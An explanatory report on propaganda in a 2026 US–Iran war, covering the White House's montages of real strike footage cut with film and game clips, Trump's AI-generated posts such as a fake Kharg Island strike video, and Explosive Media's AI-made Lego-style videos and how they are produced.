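# AI propaganda in the 2026 US–Iran war: the White House strike videos, Iran's Lego-style videos and "slopaganda"

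## The 2026 war and the order of events online

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and both sides put out short online videos to sway opinion about it. The White House posted footage of real strikes cut together with clips from films and games. Pro-Iran groups answered with videos made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request. The best known of these videos imitate the look of Lego toys and films and mock President Donald Trump. They come from Explosive Media, a small group that first described itself as independent but told the BBC in April that the Iranian government was a customer. By December, Oxford University Press had made "slopaganda", a word for this kind of material, its Word of the Year.

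Much of the material refers to specific moments in the war, sometimes within a day, and is hard to follow without knowing what happened and when.

### The war from February to December

The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with many senior officials and commanders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at US bases and at US-allied countries in the region. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel that tankers use to carry oil out of the Persian Gulf. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader on 8 March. The heaviest fighting lasted just under six weeks.

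On 7 April Trump threatened that a whole civilization would die that night unless Iran gave way. Later that day he announced a two-week ceasefire brokered by Pakistan. It was already 8 April in Tehran, so accounts differ on the date. Vice President JD Vance went to Islamabad for talks on 11 April with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. Vance left the next day without an agreement, and on 13 April the US Navy began a blockade of ships going to and from Iranian ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April, but both sides broke it many times. On 7 May, for instance, the US struck military sites in southern Iran and in Tehran, saying Iranian forces had targeted American warships.

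The two sides came closest to peace in June. Their presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that gave negotiators 60 days to settle final terms, and the blockade ended the next day. Teams under Vance and Ghalibaf opened talks that Sunday, and the mediators reported progress, according to AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026). Within days the two sides were attacking each other again. A US official then said they had agreed to stop and to let shipping through the strait, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. But the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. Strikes continued on both sides through July and August, though much less intensely than in March.

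The war is still going on, and diplomacy has not produced a settlement. In early November Iran's foreign ministry said that the two governments were exchanging messages through mediators, but days of talks with Qatar had ended with altered proposals and no breakthrough, Reuters reported in *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). A week later *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy could head off a new escalation. Araghchi wants any interim deal to also end the war in Lebanon, where Israel is fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

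By the first week of December the talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US says it is enforcing the blockade, and Iran claims control of the strait. The two militaries still exchange strikes but have not returned to the fighting of the first weeks. On 4 December an American F-16 went down over the strait. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said two days later that another US aircraft had apparently targeted the jet by mistake. British maritime monitors issued advisories on six incidents involving tankers between 4 and 6 December and classed five of them as attacks. The conflict is probably best described as a low-intensity war under a naval blockade.

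### The school in Minab

The deadliest strike on civilians came on the first day, when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday morning, which is a school day there. Boys and girls had lessons on separate floors, but early reports called it a girls' school, and it is still called that. On 4 March the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said that most of the victims appeared to be schoolgirls aged seven to twelve, as TimesLIVE (2026) reported. A later breakdown of the dead lists 73 boys and 47 girls.

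Published death tolls range from about 120 to at least 175, largely because sources count different groups. The figure of 120 covers only schoolchildren. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the total at 156. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) breaks that total down into 120 children, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. It also reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The UN mission's September report relied on Iranian officials' figures of more than 150 dead, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

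Several of the higher figures date from the first weeks, when officials were still identifying remains. On 4 March a different UN panel cited reports of more than 160 children killed, according to TimesLIVE. Later that month the fact-finding mission's chair, Sara Hossain, spoke of over 168 dead, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice. Iran's footballers later wore that number on pins when they arrived for the World Cup. "At least 175" is higher than either of the detailed counts, and 156 or 157 is the safer figure for all the dead. The 178 civilian deaths in Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) are easy to confuse with these figures, but they are the combined toll of two strikes, at Minab and at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd.

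There is now little doubt that American forces fired the missiles that hit the school. On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial US military investigation pointed to them. Two days later Trump blamed Iran, but on 19 May the head of Central Command, Brad Cooper, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, as Shalev recounts. In June Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

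The UN mission, a panel of independent experts, went further in September and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. AsiaOne reported that, according to the mission, the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, did not verify it properly, and struck the building knowing there was a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission found no evidence of military use. The Pentagon had not published any findings by then.

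Araghchi posted a photograph of diggers preparing rows of graves for the children, and AI models wrongly matched it to other disasters. Fact-checkers later confirmed that the photograph was genuine.

### Who could get online in Iran

Information from inside the country was scarce because most Iranians had lost their connection to the outside world. The authorities had shut down the internet during the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, again from about 8 January 2026 during mass protests, and once more when the bombing began. In March, the UN mission warned that the latest shutdown had left people without news of the attacks or contact with relatives, and that repression gets worse under such conditions (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen*, 2026).

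Iran's official toll for the January crackdown on protests is 3,038 dead, but the UN fact-finding mission believes the real toll is far higher. It concluded that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity. The security forces killed at least 221 children and detained tens of thousands of people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

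EBU Spotlight, a fact-checking network of European public broadcasters, reported in *'Slopaganda'* that the blackout still affected most Iranians in mid-April. Explosive Media's spokesman, who goes by Mr Explosive, told the BBC that the government had granted him "journalist internet". NetBlocks, a group that monitors outages, reported that regime figures and "whitelisted" influencers could also use social media freely. But most people in Iran could not easily have watched the videos on X or YouTube, so the views came largely from abroad.

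Iran imposed the most sweeping restrictions, but its opponents also limited what people could see. The US government pressed two satellite companies, Vantor and Planet, to delay or withhold pictures of the war zone, and Israel's military censor vetted footage of the damage from Iranian missiles. So for long stretches, people following the war from abroad had few independent ways to check the many videos they saw.

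### The main actors

On the American side, the White House posted its strike videos on its official accounts, and Trump posts AI-generated pictures on Truth Social, the network he owns. One in April showed him as Jesus, healing someone in a hospital bed. He said he had thought the figure was a doctor, and the post later disappeared.

Iran's material comes from a wider mix of sources. Explosive Media, also known as Explosive News or Akhbar Enfejari, makes the Lego-style videos. Iranian embassies repost them on X, along with memes from other accounts. EBU Spotlight confirmed that the embassy accounts it examined were authentic, since the foreign ministry's website lists them. The ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, has publicly defended Explosive Media. Freelancers such as Mujtaba Arts, a self-described "AI visual Artist", also make content. The embassies have also shared work by people with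 no link to Iran, including Snicklink, a German AI comedian.

The companies that run the platforms had a part as well, YouTube above all, because it banned Explosive Media's channel.

### The war and the videos, side by side

The exact day of the YouTube ban is unclear, but it had happened by about 17 April.

| Date in 2026 | The war | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The US and Israel begin their strikes; missiles hit the Minab school | |
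| Early March | Heavy bombing continues; Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz | The White House posts a video that mixes real strikes with film and game clips |
| By mid-April | Trump announces a ceasefire on 7 April | The first Lego-style videos have gone viral |
| By mid-April | The Islamabad talks open on 11 April and fail | YouTube bans Explosive Media's channel |
| Mid-April | The US blockade begins on 13 April | The BBC releases its interview with Mr Explosive |
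| July | The ceasefire collapses; the blockade returns | Videos appear about the Republican politician Lindsey Graham and the pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer |
| August | The two sides go on exchanging strikes | Trump posts AI-generated material |
| November | Contacts through mediators bring no breakthrough | Trump posts more AI-generated material |
| 1 December | Talks have stalled | Oxford names "slopaganda" its Word of the Year |

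### Slop, propaganda and deepfakes

Propaganda is communication meant to shape beliefs or feelings for a political end. It may be true, false or a mixture, though Oxford's stricter definition requires the information to be biased or misleading. AI slop is AI-generated content that is cheap to make, published in bulk and unrequested by most people who see it. Slopaganda, which combines the two, is propaganda made with generative AI and spread widely online.

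Oxford announced "slopaganda" as its word of the year in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, and its own definition adds that the propaganda is "low-quality". The word's relative frequency rose by 1,300% in a year, to fourteen times its earlier level, according to Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026). The rise was presumably from a low base, since three academics had introduced the term in its present sense only at the end of 2025.

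Unlike slopaganda, a deepfake is AI-generated media made to pass as a real recording. Nobody will mistake a plastic figure of Trump for real footage of him. Casper Grathwohl, the president of Oxford Languages, makes a similar distinction between deepfakes, which are meant to deceive, and slopaganda, which often uses absurd images to influence people's feelings.

The distinction is useful but can mislead, because an obviously artificial video can still make a false or baseless claim. In April, Iran's embassy in Bulgaria shared an AI-generated video in which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, holds files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and makes Trump dance on command. No viewer would mistake it for a recording, but it suggests that Netanyahu blackmailed Trump into the war, a claim for which EBU Spotlight found no evidence. The distinction also fits the White House's March video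 poorly, because the strikes it showed were real and it counts as propaganda whether or not anyone used AI to make it.

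## The White House videos that mixed real strikes with films and games

On the evening of 5 March 2026, the sixth day of the war, the White House posted a 42-second video on its X account with the caption "JUSTICE THE AMERICAN WAY", a flag and a fire emoji. It mixes footage of real American strikes with shots from more than a dozen films, television series and games. Some outlets give the date as 6 March, probably because the post went up so late.

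It was one of a long series. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside the White House's Meme Strategy to Sell the Iran War* drew on more than 100 videos that the White House had posted on TikTok and X since the war began. Military Times (2026) reported that on 6 March alone the White House published six posts that paired strike footage with popular films, shows, sport or music.

### The "Justice the American way" video

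The video opens with Robert Downey Jr. as Iron Man, who says "Wake up, daddy's home." That may be a nod to NATO's chief, Mark Rutte, who once called Trump "daddy", according to The Times of Israel's *White House posts montage of movie clips and real strikes on Iran*. Then come Russell Crowe in *Gladiator*, Mel Gibson in *Braveheart*, Tom Cruise in *Top Gun: Maverick* and Keanu Reeves in *John Wick*, with explosions in between. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turns up in a clip from a real briefing, saying "F-A", and a robot from *Transformers* completes the phrase with "time to find out". (The full version is "fuck around and find out", a favourite in the administration.)

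The caption adapts a line from *Superman*. The video includes Christopher Reeve saying the original line, "Truth, Justice and the American Way", according to Cosmic Book News' *White House Video Uses Superman, Iron Man, Deadpool And More Hollywood Clips*. It also uses clips from *Deadpool*, *Star Wars*, *Breaking Bad*, *Better Call Saul*, the war comedy *Tropic Thunder* and the game *Halo*. According to Newswav, the video ends with a US strike hitting an Iranian ship, an animated character shouting "Now end this!", and the White House logo appearing while a voice from the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* says "Flawless victory".

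The strike footage came from the US military, according to The Times of Israel, but viewers get no dates or places for it. An Associated Press report carried by The Republic said only that it was "presumably" from the Iran war. That caution was sensible, because at least one other post in the series used old material. On 3 March the White House posted a 38-second TikTok clip captioned "OPERATION EPIC FURY", the administration's name for the campaign. Reuters established that some of the aircraft in it came from older stock footage, according to Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026).

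The White House's video-game montages "appeared to be made without AI enhancements", according to Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes*. This is plausible, since ordinary editing software can do everything in the 42-second video. Within days, David Mouriquand of Euronews reported in *Why the White House's Hollywood-themed Iran war propaganda video is a new low* (2026) that many people mocking the video online had called it slopaganda. The word doesn't strictly fit a video made without generative AI, though it does fit much of what Trump posted on his own account.

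### The other videos and their view counts

The day before, the White House had posted a video of about a minute based on *Call of Duty*, a series of first-person shooting games. It starts with a player in the 2022 edition calling in a "mass guided bomb", a weapon that ends the match and that players earn by killing 30 opponents without dying. Footage of real strikes follows, set to a rap track by Childish Gambino. The editors overlaid parts of the game's on-screen display and added its "+100" score each time an American bomb destroyed something, according to Courthouse News' *'Not on the bingo card'*.

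Another post borrowed from *Grand Theft Auto*. A character from the game mutters "Ah shit, here we go again", a US strike hits what looks like a box truck, and the word "wasted", which the game uses to mark a death, appears on screen. In a 14-second clip, the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants asks "Wanna see me do it again?" between explosions. Other posts used football tackles, baseball home runs, the Nintendo game *Wii Sports* and a green lizard from a Pixar film who taps a button to launch missiles.

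Reuters and PBS published view counts for four of the posts:

| Post | Posted | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation Epic Fury" clip with stock footage | 3 March | Over 18 million by 9 March |
| *Call of Duty* video | 4 March | Over 58 million by 9 March |
| "Justice the American way" | 5 March | Over 64 million on X by 19 March |
| SpongeBob clip | By 6 March | Over 9 million on X and TikTok by 9 March |

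The 64 million figure comes from *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war* (Landers, 2026), a PBS report that also noted that the *Call of Duty* video had since come down. A senior official told Politico that the videos as a whole had drawn more than 3 billion "impressions" in four days, according to The Daily Beast. That figure is the White House's own, and an impression usually means only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

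### How the editing works

The basic technique is to show a real explosion where the viewer expects the result of an action in a film or game. Iron Man makes a threat, and the video cuts to an explosion in Iran. A batter swings, and the crack of the bat runs into the sound of the blast. In the *Call of Duty* video, the explosion also earns points, so a strike looks like progress towards winning. Stoddart (2026), in *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage*, pointed out that this video gives no indication of which images are real and which come from the game.

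The real strike footage already looks a little like a game. Cameras on aircraft and weapons show a vehicle or a building from far away, then a flash. If anyone was in the box truck, the viewer never sees them. "There are no human beings," Roger Stahl, who studies propaganda and war at the University of Georgia, told Landers. He added that there were no schoolchildren and no hint that anyone was suffering at the other end. In his account, the videos combine a fantasy that frames the strike with footage that sanitizes it.

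The second of these is much older than the internet. The historian Susan Carruthers observed in Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026) that television coverage of the 1991 Gulf War made war look bloodless and precise. The "gleefulness" about the taking of human life struck her as new. Governments had also used films and games to promote earlier wars, but the Associated Press could find no previous White House that had built and distributed anything quite like these videos.

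These experts interpreted the footage but didn't measure its effect on viewers. The choice of characters also complicates the message. Mouriquand noted that Walter White of *Breaking Bad* and Kylo Ren of *Star Wars* are villains, that *Tropic Thunder* makes fun of war films, and that the hero of *Braveheart* is fighting off a foreign invader. But each character is on screen for only a second or two, so most viewers probably just recognise a famous face looking fierce.

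Some of the videos contrasted sharply with news from the war. On the day that a refuelling plane crashed and killed six American service members, the White House posted a video that cut between explosions in Iran and celebrations from the Wii game. On 9 March, a day after news organisations reported on footage of a Tomahawk missile striking near the school in Minab, it posted missile strikes set to the rapper Nelly's "Here Comes the Boom". Both examples come from *In Trump's war messaging, veterans see something new*, a Washington Post article in the Daily Herald. Nobody has shown that White House staff timed the posts deliberately.

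### The White House's defence

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly gave several outlets the same statement. She said the "legacy media" wanted the White House to apologise for highlighting the military's "incredible success", but that the White House would keep showing Iran's missiles and production facilities "being destroyed in real time". Axios' *The gamification of war* (2026) quotes her reply to the charge of disrespect, "No one is mocking our soldiers". Her colleague Olivia Wales said Trump "grieves for our fallen heroes". The White House also told PBS that the videos were a modern way to reach younger people.

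Steven Cheung, the communications director, thanked CNN for airing "all of our banger videos" in a critical segment, and he posted a *Grand Theft Auto* cheat code for unlocking weapons. When the singer Kesha objected to the use of her song "Blow", he wrote that such complaints only brought "more attention and more view counts". He may well be right, but if so, some of the tens of millions of views came from people drawn by the controversy, and the totals are poor evidence that Americans liked the videos.

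Malcolm Davis, a 21-year-old student who had worked to get out the vote for Trump in 2024, told the Washington Post that the memes showed "how strong and powerful America is". He could see why others found them in poor taste.

### The objections

Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat who was wounded in combat in Iraq, criticized the video's last line. Six Americans were dead, she wrote, "And you're calling this a flawless victory." Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained of "SpongeBob memes" about a war in which children and American soldiers were dying, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House's bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics* (2026).

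Veterans also criticized the videos, and their objections are harder to dismiss as partisan than those of Democrats. Joe Buccino, a retired colonel and former spokesman for Central Command, told the Washington Post he felt disgust. John Vick, who runs the conservative group Concerned Veterans for America, thought the military's success deserved celebration but that "gamifying" the war undermined the sacrifice of the dead and obscured the cost of an open-ended conflict. Joey Coon, who deployed to Iraq in 2005 with the National Guard, said, "If war is a game, then it's pretty easy to press start," and worried about what Americans would put up with next.

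Karen Meredith, whose son died in Iraq and who works for the left-leaning group VoteVets, said the videos hurt bereaved families every day. Even Nathan Hughes, whom Trump had pardoned for his part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, asked why the White House was posting "cringe memes" just after the strike on the school. These two reactions don't show how veterans or Trump voters felt in general.

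Cardinal Blase Cupich, the Catholic archbishop of Chicago, made the longest moral case against the videos. He said the government was treating Iranians' suffering as "a backdrop for our own entertainment", something to swipe through in the queue at the grocery store. He also thinks that people who are thrilled by destruction lose some of their own humanity.

People whose work was in the videos complained that nobody had asked them. Ben Stiller, who directed *Tropic Thunder*, told the White House to remove his clip and wrote that "War is not a movie." Steve Downes, the voice of the soldier Master Chief in *Halo*, demanded the same and called the result "disgusting and juvenile war porn". The National Football League and Major League Baseball would not comment on the use of their footage. The Republic reported that the White House would not say whether it would accommodate artists who objected.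 Two weeks later the video was apparently still up.

### Who the videos were for

The White House videos were for an American audience. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told RTÉ News that content glorifying violence and the military appeals to "the same US-based demographic" that Trump's team has courted for years. He sees the posts as a continuation of a domestic political campaign, whereas Iran is fighting "a global war". Iran can't beat the US and Israel by force, so Linvill thinks propaganda is one of the tools it has to use, as he explained in *Slopaganda - how Iran's viral videos skewer the US*.

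Analysts also told the Associated Press that the White House memes were for Americans, and that the internet shutdown would have made it hard to reach ordinary Iranians, according to Fortune (2026). Netanyahu did try to reach them early in the war, with a video that used AI to make him appear to speak Farsi, in which he urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The White House clips depend on American football and American cartoons, and Washington made little attempt to answer Iran's videos abroad.

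Some former officials thought this was the wrong audience. James Glassman, who ran public diplomacy at the State Department under George W. Bush, told Reuters that the US should be explaining to Iranians why it was bombing them, "not how we are blowing stuff up". Kristopher Purcell, who worked in Bush's White House before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, believed the videos were aimed at young men, who had voted strongly for Trump. He contrasted the videos with the months Bush's team had spent making its case before that war.

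Linvill's account doesn't settle whether Trump's usual audience wanted this message. Trump had campaigned on keeping out of foreign wars, and Matthew Baum, who studies political communication at Harvard, told Reuters that the president's base was "not exactly entirely on board" with this one. The domestic and global campaigns also overlapped. Iran's video makers used American toys and politics, so they were partly competing with the White House for the same viewers.

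### Trump's own AI posts

The White House made its montages from existing footage, but Trump's personal Truth Social account is full of AI-generated pictures and clips, at least some of them made by outsiders. He was sharing them before the war. On 18 October 2025, as nearly seven million people joined "No Kings" marches against him, he posted an AI-generated video that showed him wearing a crown, flying a fighter jet labelled "KING TRUMP" and dumping brown sludge on protesters, according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025). The Express Tribune's *AI-generated 'King Trump' dumps on 'No Kings' protestors from fighter jet* reported that the 19-second video carries the watermark of a creator called @XERIAS_X.

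The earlier video already had much of the March style. Its soundtrack is "Danger Zone", the song from *Top Gun*. When the singer, Kenny Loggins, objected, the White House replied with a line from the film, "I FEEL THE NEED FOR SPEED" (Fortune, *White House responds to Kenny Loggins' demand it stop using 'Danger Zone'*, 2025). The video targeted Americans who opposed the president, and five months later the White House used the same mix of mockery and heroics borrowed from popular culture against Iran.

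Late on 12 April, Trump posted a picture of himself as a Christ-like healer. It shows him in white and red robes with one hand on a sick man's forehead and light coming from the other. He had just called Pope Leo XIV, who was urging an end to the war, "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". The post stayed up for roughly 13 hours, according to Stoddart's *Trump takes down image from social media* (2026). Camino Gonzalez's *Trump posts and then deletes Jesus-like AI image of himself* (2026) reported that Trump gave no reason for deleting it.

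Prominent Christian allies of the administration were among those who expressed discomfort with the picture of Trump, according to Axios' *Christians condemn Trump post depicting him as Jesus-like figure* (2026). An Iranian embassy later put out its own remix. But the picture could hardly mislead anyone about an event, and neither could the jet.

### The Kharg Island video

Unlike the others, the video Trump posted on the night of Sunday 30 August could be mistaken for news. He wrote "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" above a clip of large explosions. The Kharg terminal handled 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war, and an attack on it would have been a major escalation. At first, Reuters could not tell whether the post was a threat or an attack was under way. *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (Stewart and Lawder, 2026) reported that there was still no evidence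 of an attack several hours later. Reuters ran the clip through detection software and concluded that it was most likely synthetic.

Descriptions of the footage vary. The Nightly's *Donald Trump shares AI video of Kharg Island being bombed* describes a ten-second clip in which fire spreads from the island to a tanker, which explodes. The Washington Examiner's *Trump posts video of 'Kharg Island being blown to smithereens'* describes the bombing of an industrial site, seen from behind a pilot's head. Trump posted two AI videos of bombardment that night, so the outlets may have been describing different ones.

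Several things made the claim believable. Hours earlier, American forces had hit rocket launchers on Larak, another Iranian island about 660 km to the east, in the first known US strikes since late July. They had also bombed Kharg in March, a raid Trump called "one of the most powerful bombing raids in the History of the Middle East", according to Euronews' *Trump threatens Iran's oil infrastructure after US bombs Kharg Island* (2026). Asianet Newsable reported that he also released real footage of it. During new strikes in July, he posted several more videos of explosions in Iran, so anyone who followed his account had good reason to think that a clip of a burning island showed another real strike.

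The White House and the Pentagon did not immediately reply to Reuters. The next day Vance told reporters that Trump "likes to switch it up on social media a little bit" and was "sending a message to the Iranians". He also claimed that the president doesn't announce military action on social media, but *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up' by posting AI video* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News Hour, points out that Trump makes virtually all such announcements there. The post matters mainly because Trump uses social media this way and commands the forces that could have carried out the attack, whereas the same ten-second video from an anonymous account would have been one more fake among thousands.

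Whether the clip counts as a deepfake depends on what he intended. If Vance is right, he meant it as a threat, and the Associated Press did call the attack "stylized" and "imaginary". But the caption describes the bombing as happening, and Reuters, with reporters in several countries, needed hours and detection software to be fairly sure that it was not. *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, describes the post as misinformation that risked escalating the conflict. The summary is AI-generated and is not the OECD's official view, but the concern is reasonable, because Iranian commanders could have read the post as Reuters first did, with much less time to check.

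### The kneeling soldiers

On 15 November, Trump posted a video of rows of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway, seven months after it had been publicly identified as AI-generated. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Deploying U.S. Soldiers Kneeling In Prayer On A Runway*, had traced it to a TikTok account that posted it on 5 April with the notice "Creator labeled as AI-generated". The account specialises in videos of crowds praying in places like grocery stores and gyms. A detection tool also put the likelihood that the video was AI-generated at 91.6%, though the creator's label is better evidence.

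That label was missing from Trump's post, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's AI-Generated Video of Praying Troops Called 'Absolutely Sickening'* (2026). Viewers could easily believe the soldiers were real, as with the explosions at Kharg, although this clip made no claim about a particular event and could not have set off a military response. It gave a false picture of how the troops were coping. Sailors on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush had just learned that they would be away past the holidays. Hours before the post, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* had reported that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites, according to Willis's *Trump drops 'absolutely sickening' AI troop video* (2026). The critics Willis quoted were liberal commentators who oppose Trump on most things, and there is no sign that the reaction put him off. On 6 December he shared an apparently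 AI-generated video of babies saluting soldiers, according to Raw Story's *'So cute!' Trump gushes over seemingly fake video of talking babies* (2026).

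## How Explosive Media makes its Lego-style videos

Explosive Media uses AI to generate its scenes and songs, whereas the White House cut its montages from existing footage. The group's members say that a team of about ten can make a two-minute video in a day. They did not have this process when they started, less than a year before the war.

### From talking heads to toy figures

The group opened its Telegram and Instagram accounts on 25 June 2025, as the 12-day war with Israel was ending. Its first videos were one-minute vertical clips in which presenters talked about the war in Farsi, and few people watched them. This history comes from *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign influence operations.

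On 7 March 2026, a week into the new war, the group switched to English and to AI-generated Lego-style figures. The change of language probably mattered as much as the figures, because most Iranians had lost their internet connection by then and a clip in Farsi had a small audience. When the first English video became popular, the group opened accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky, UpScrolled, Spotify and SoundCloud. It had called itself Akhbar Enfejari before switching to the English name, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. It still makes Farsi videos for Telegram, some with toy figures and some with human presenters.

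By December the group was respectable enough in Tehran for the state broadcaster Press TV to celebrate it in *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026).

Explosive Media may not have come up with the format. IntelliNews credits the first Lego-style film of the war to Revayat-e Fath, a state-run institute that released a two-minute animation soon after the opening strikes. In it, a toy Trump sits with Netanyahu and the devil, leafing through an album labelled "the Epstein file". He presses a red button, a missile flies towards Iran, and the film cuts to the school in Minab. The rest shows Iran retaliating across the region.

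In *Lego Propaganda*, an article for the news site IranWire, Tabriz (2026) describes a film with a similar plot, titled "Narrative of Conquest", but credits it to the people behind Explosive Media. "Revayat-e Fath" means roughly the same thing in Persian, so somebody may have confused the institute's name with the film's. The article's dates don't clear this up, because Tabriz writes that the group announced itself on X after YouTube removed the film, but dates the announcement to 27 February, the day before the war began.

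It is also unclear who made the later videos. Most of the viral ones carry the logo "Explosive News Team", but some people attribute them to Revayat-e Fath, according to The Strategist's *What to learn from Iran's outperformance in its meme war*. If IntelliNews is right about the first film and RRM Canada is right about 7 March, a state body tried the format first and Explosive Media adopted it within days. The two may also have worked together from the start.

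Lego-style propaganda existed before the 2026 war. Tabriz notes that China used similar imagery during the Covid-19 pandemic and that Russia used related methods around elections in Moldova. 404 Media (2026) called one Explosive Media film the latest in a long line of AI-generated Lego videos mocking Trump and Netanyahu, and thought that what was new in 2026 was the speed and scale.

### What the members say about themselves

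The members are anonymous, and nearly everything known about the team comes from what they have told journalists. One described it to The New Yorker as a "student-led media team with a background in social activism". Members are 19 to 25 years old, according to Tabriz's summary of that interview. According to AIChief, they told The Verge that there were about ten of them, while a podcast interview with VICE News put the number at fewer than ten. In the VICE interview, they called themselves "guerrilla soldiers in the propaganda war".

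These figures agree with each other, but they all come from the group. Its account of its finances is less consistent. According to McNeil (2026), in *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*, the group said in early April that it received no funding and was "just a group of friends working voluntarily", using their own laptops and paying for their own internet. Within days, Mr Explosive told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer.

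The team has said little about who does what. RRM Canada thinks that one of the presenters from 2025, a man who appears in more than twenty of the Farsi clips, is probably involved in production. Instagram listed an account that seems to be his as a collaborator on a Lego-style video posted on 17 March, and Meta's rules require a collaborator to approve that credit. The other jobs have to be guessed from the videos. Somebody writes rhyming insults in idiomatic English and follows American political gossip closely. Others presumably run the AI tools and edit, though in a group this small the same people may do several of these jobs.

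### From a news event to a finished video

According to AIChief, the group told The Verge that its members list ideas, write a script, use AI to generate the footage and a song, and then put everything together in editing software.

The ideas usually come from the news. After the US Navy began its blockade in April, for instance, a Lego-style video put Trump in a version of *Pirates of the Caribbean* in which American ships sink while trying to blockade Iran's ports. Other subjects are easier to plan for, such as Iran's traditional end-of-year celebrations, which the video of 17 March marked.

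Most of the videos have a hip-hop soundtrack, so much of the script is in the lyrics. In one, an Iranian commander raps, "You thought you ran the globe, sitting on your throne", while Trump falls into a bullseye made of Epstein files. Music generators can turn lyrics and a short description of a style into a complete song with vocals within minutes. Tabriz writes that the videos use "a range of Western songs", but AI generated at least the best-known rap, whose hook spells out "L.O.S.E.R." The songs are also on Spotify and SoundCloud. Some Americans have filmed themselves lip-syncing and dancing to them, which "makes us very happy", the group said in an interview published by The Press Project.

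The group has been vaguer about how it turns a script into video. Commercial AI studios are more open, and *AI Video Goes Mainstream* describes how two of them work. The Dor Brothers brainstorm a concept and ask chatbots such as ChatGPT to turn it into prompts, which are written instructions for an AI model. They enter the prompts into image generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, then refine them for a video generator such as Runway Gen-4 or Google's Veo 3, which produces short clips. Finally, they do ordinary editing.

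Explosive Media may well do something similar, although it could also generate video directly from text. Many video generators can start from a still picture, which fixes a character's appearance. A team with one good picture of a toy Trump can reuse it in every clip and in later videos.

Much of the labour goes into generating clips that are then discarded. Genre.ai, the other studio in that article, generated 300 to 400 clips for an advertisement and kept 15, or roughly one in every 20 to 27. If a two-minute Lego-style video has 40 three-second shots, the team would need about 800 to 1,100 clips at the same rate, or about 100 for each of ten people. They could make that many in a long day. Toy figures probably need fewer attempts than realistic actors, so the real number may be much lower.

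The group's own spokesperson also said that members, working full time, could make a two-minute video in about 24 hours, according to Cline's *Legos at War* (2026), an article by a retired US Army intelligence officer. Estimates of how often they do it vary a lot. Tabriz counted at least two videos a week in April, which would have meant about 18 by the second week of May, yet Cline put the total at about ten at that point. AIChief describes new videos as "often daily". Perhaps Cline counted only the full-length films, since the group also posts teasers. Unless AIChief is right, 24 hours looks like the pace the team can reach when news breaks, and most videos could have taken longer.

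None of these accounts names the AI models the group uses or gives a cost per video. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* judged that the Lego clips, like the Iranian embassies' memes, were inexpensive and relied on "off-the-shelf AI models and consumer apps". This is an outsider's inference, but it seems likely because commercial tools were already good enough and a group of students had little reason to build their own. Tabriz mentions that Veo 3 was among the tools behind fake war footage from the June 2025 conflict, but that doesn't show which tools Explosive Media used nine months later.

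For a team working inside Iran, internet access would have been harder to get than the tools. Video generators generally run on remote servers, so the team would have had to send out prompts and download hundreds of clips while most of the country was offline. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human-rights group that works on AI video evidence, told McNeil that anyone with the bandwidth to generate and upload such videos must be cooperating with the regime, "officially or unofficially". Her argument is evidence that the team has the regime's permission, but it is much weaker evidence about who writes the scripts.

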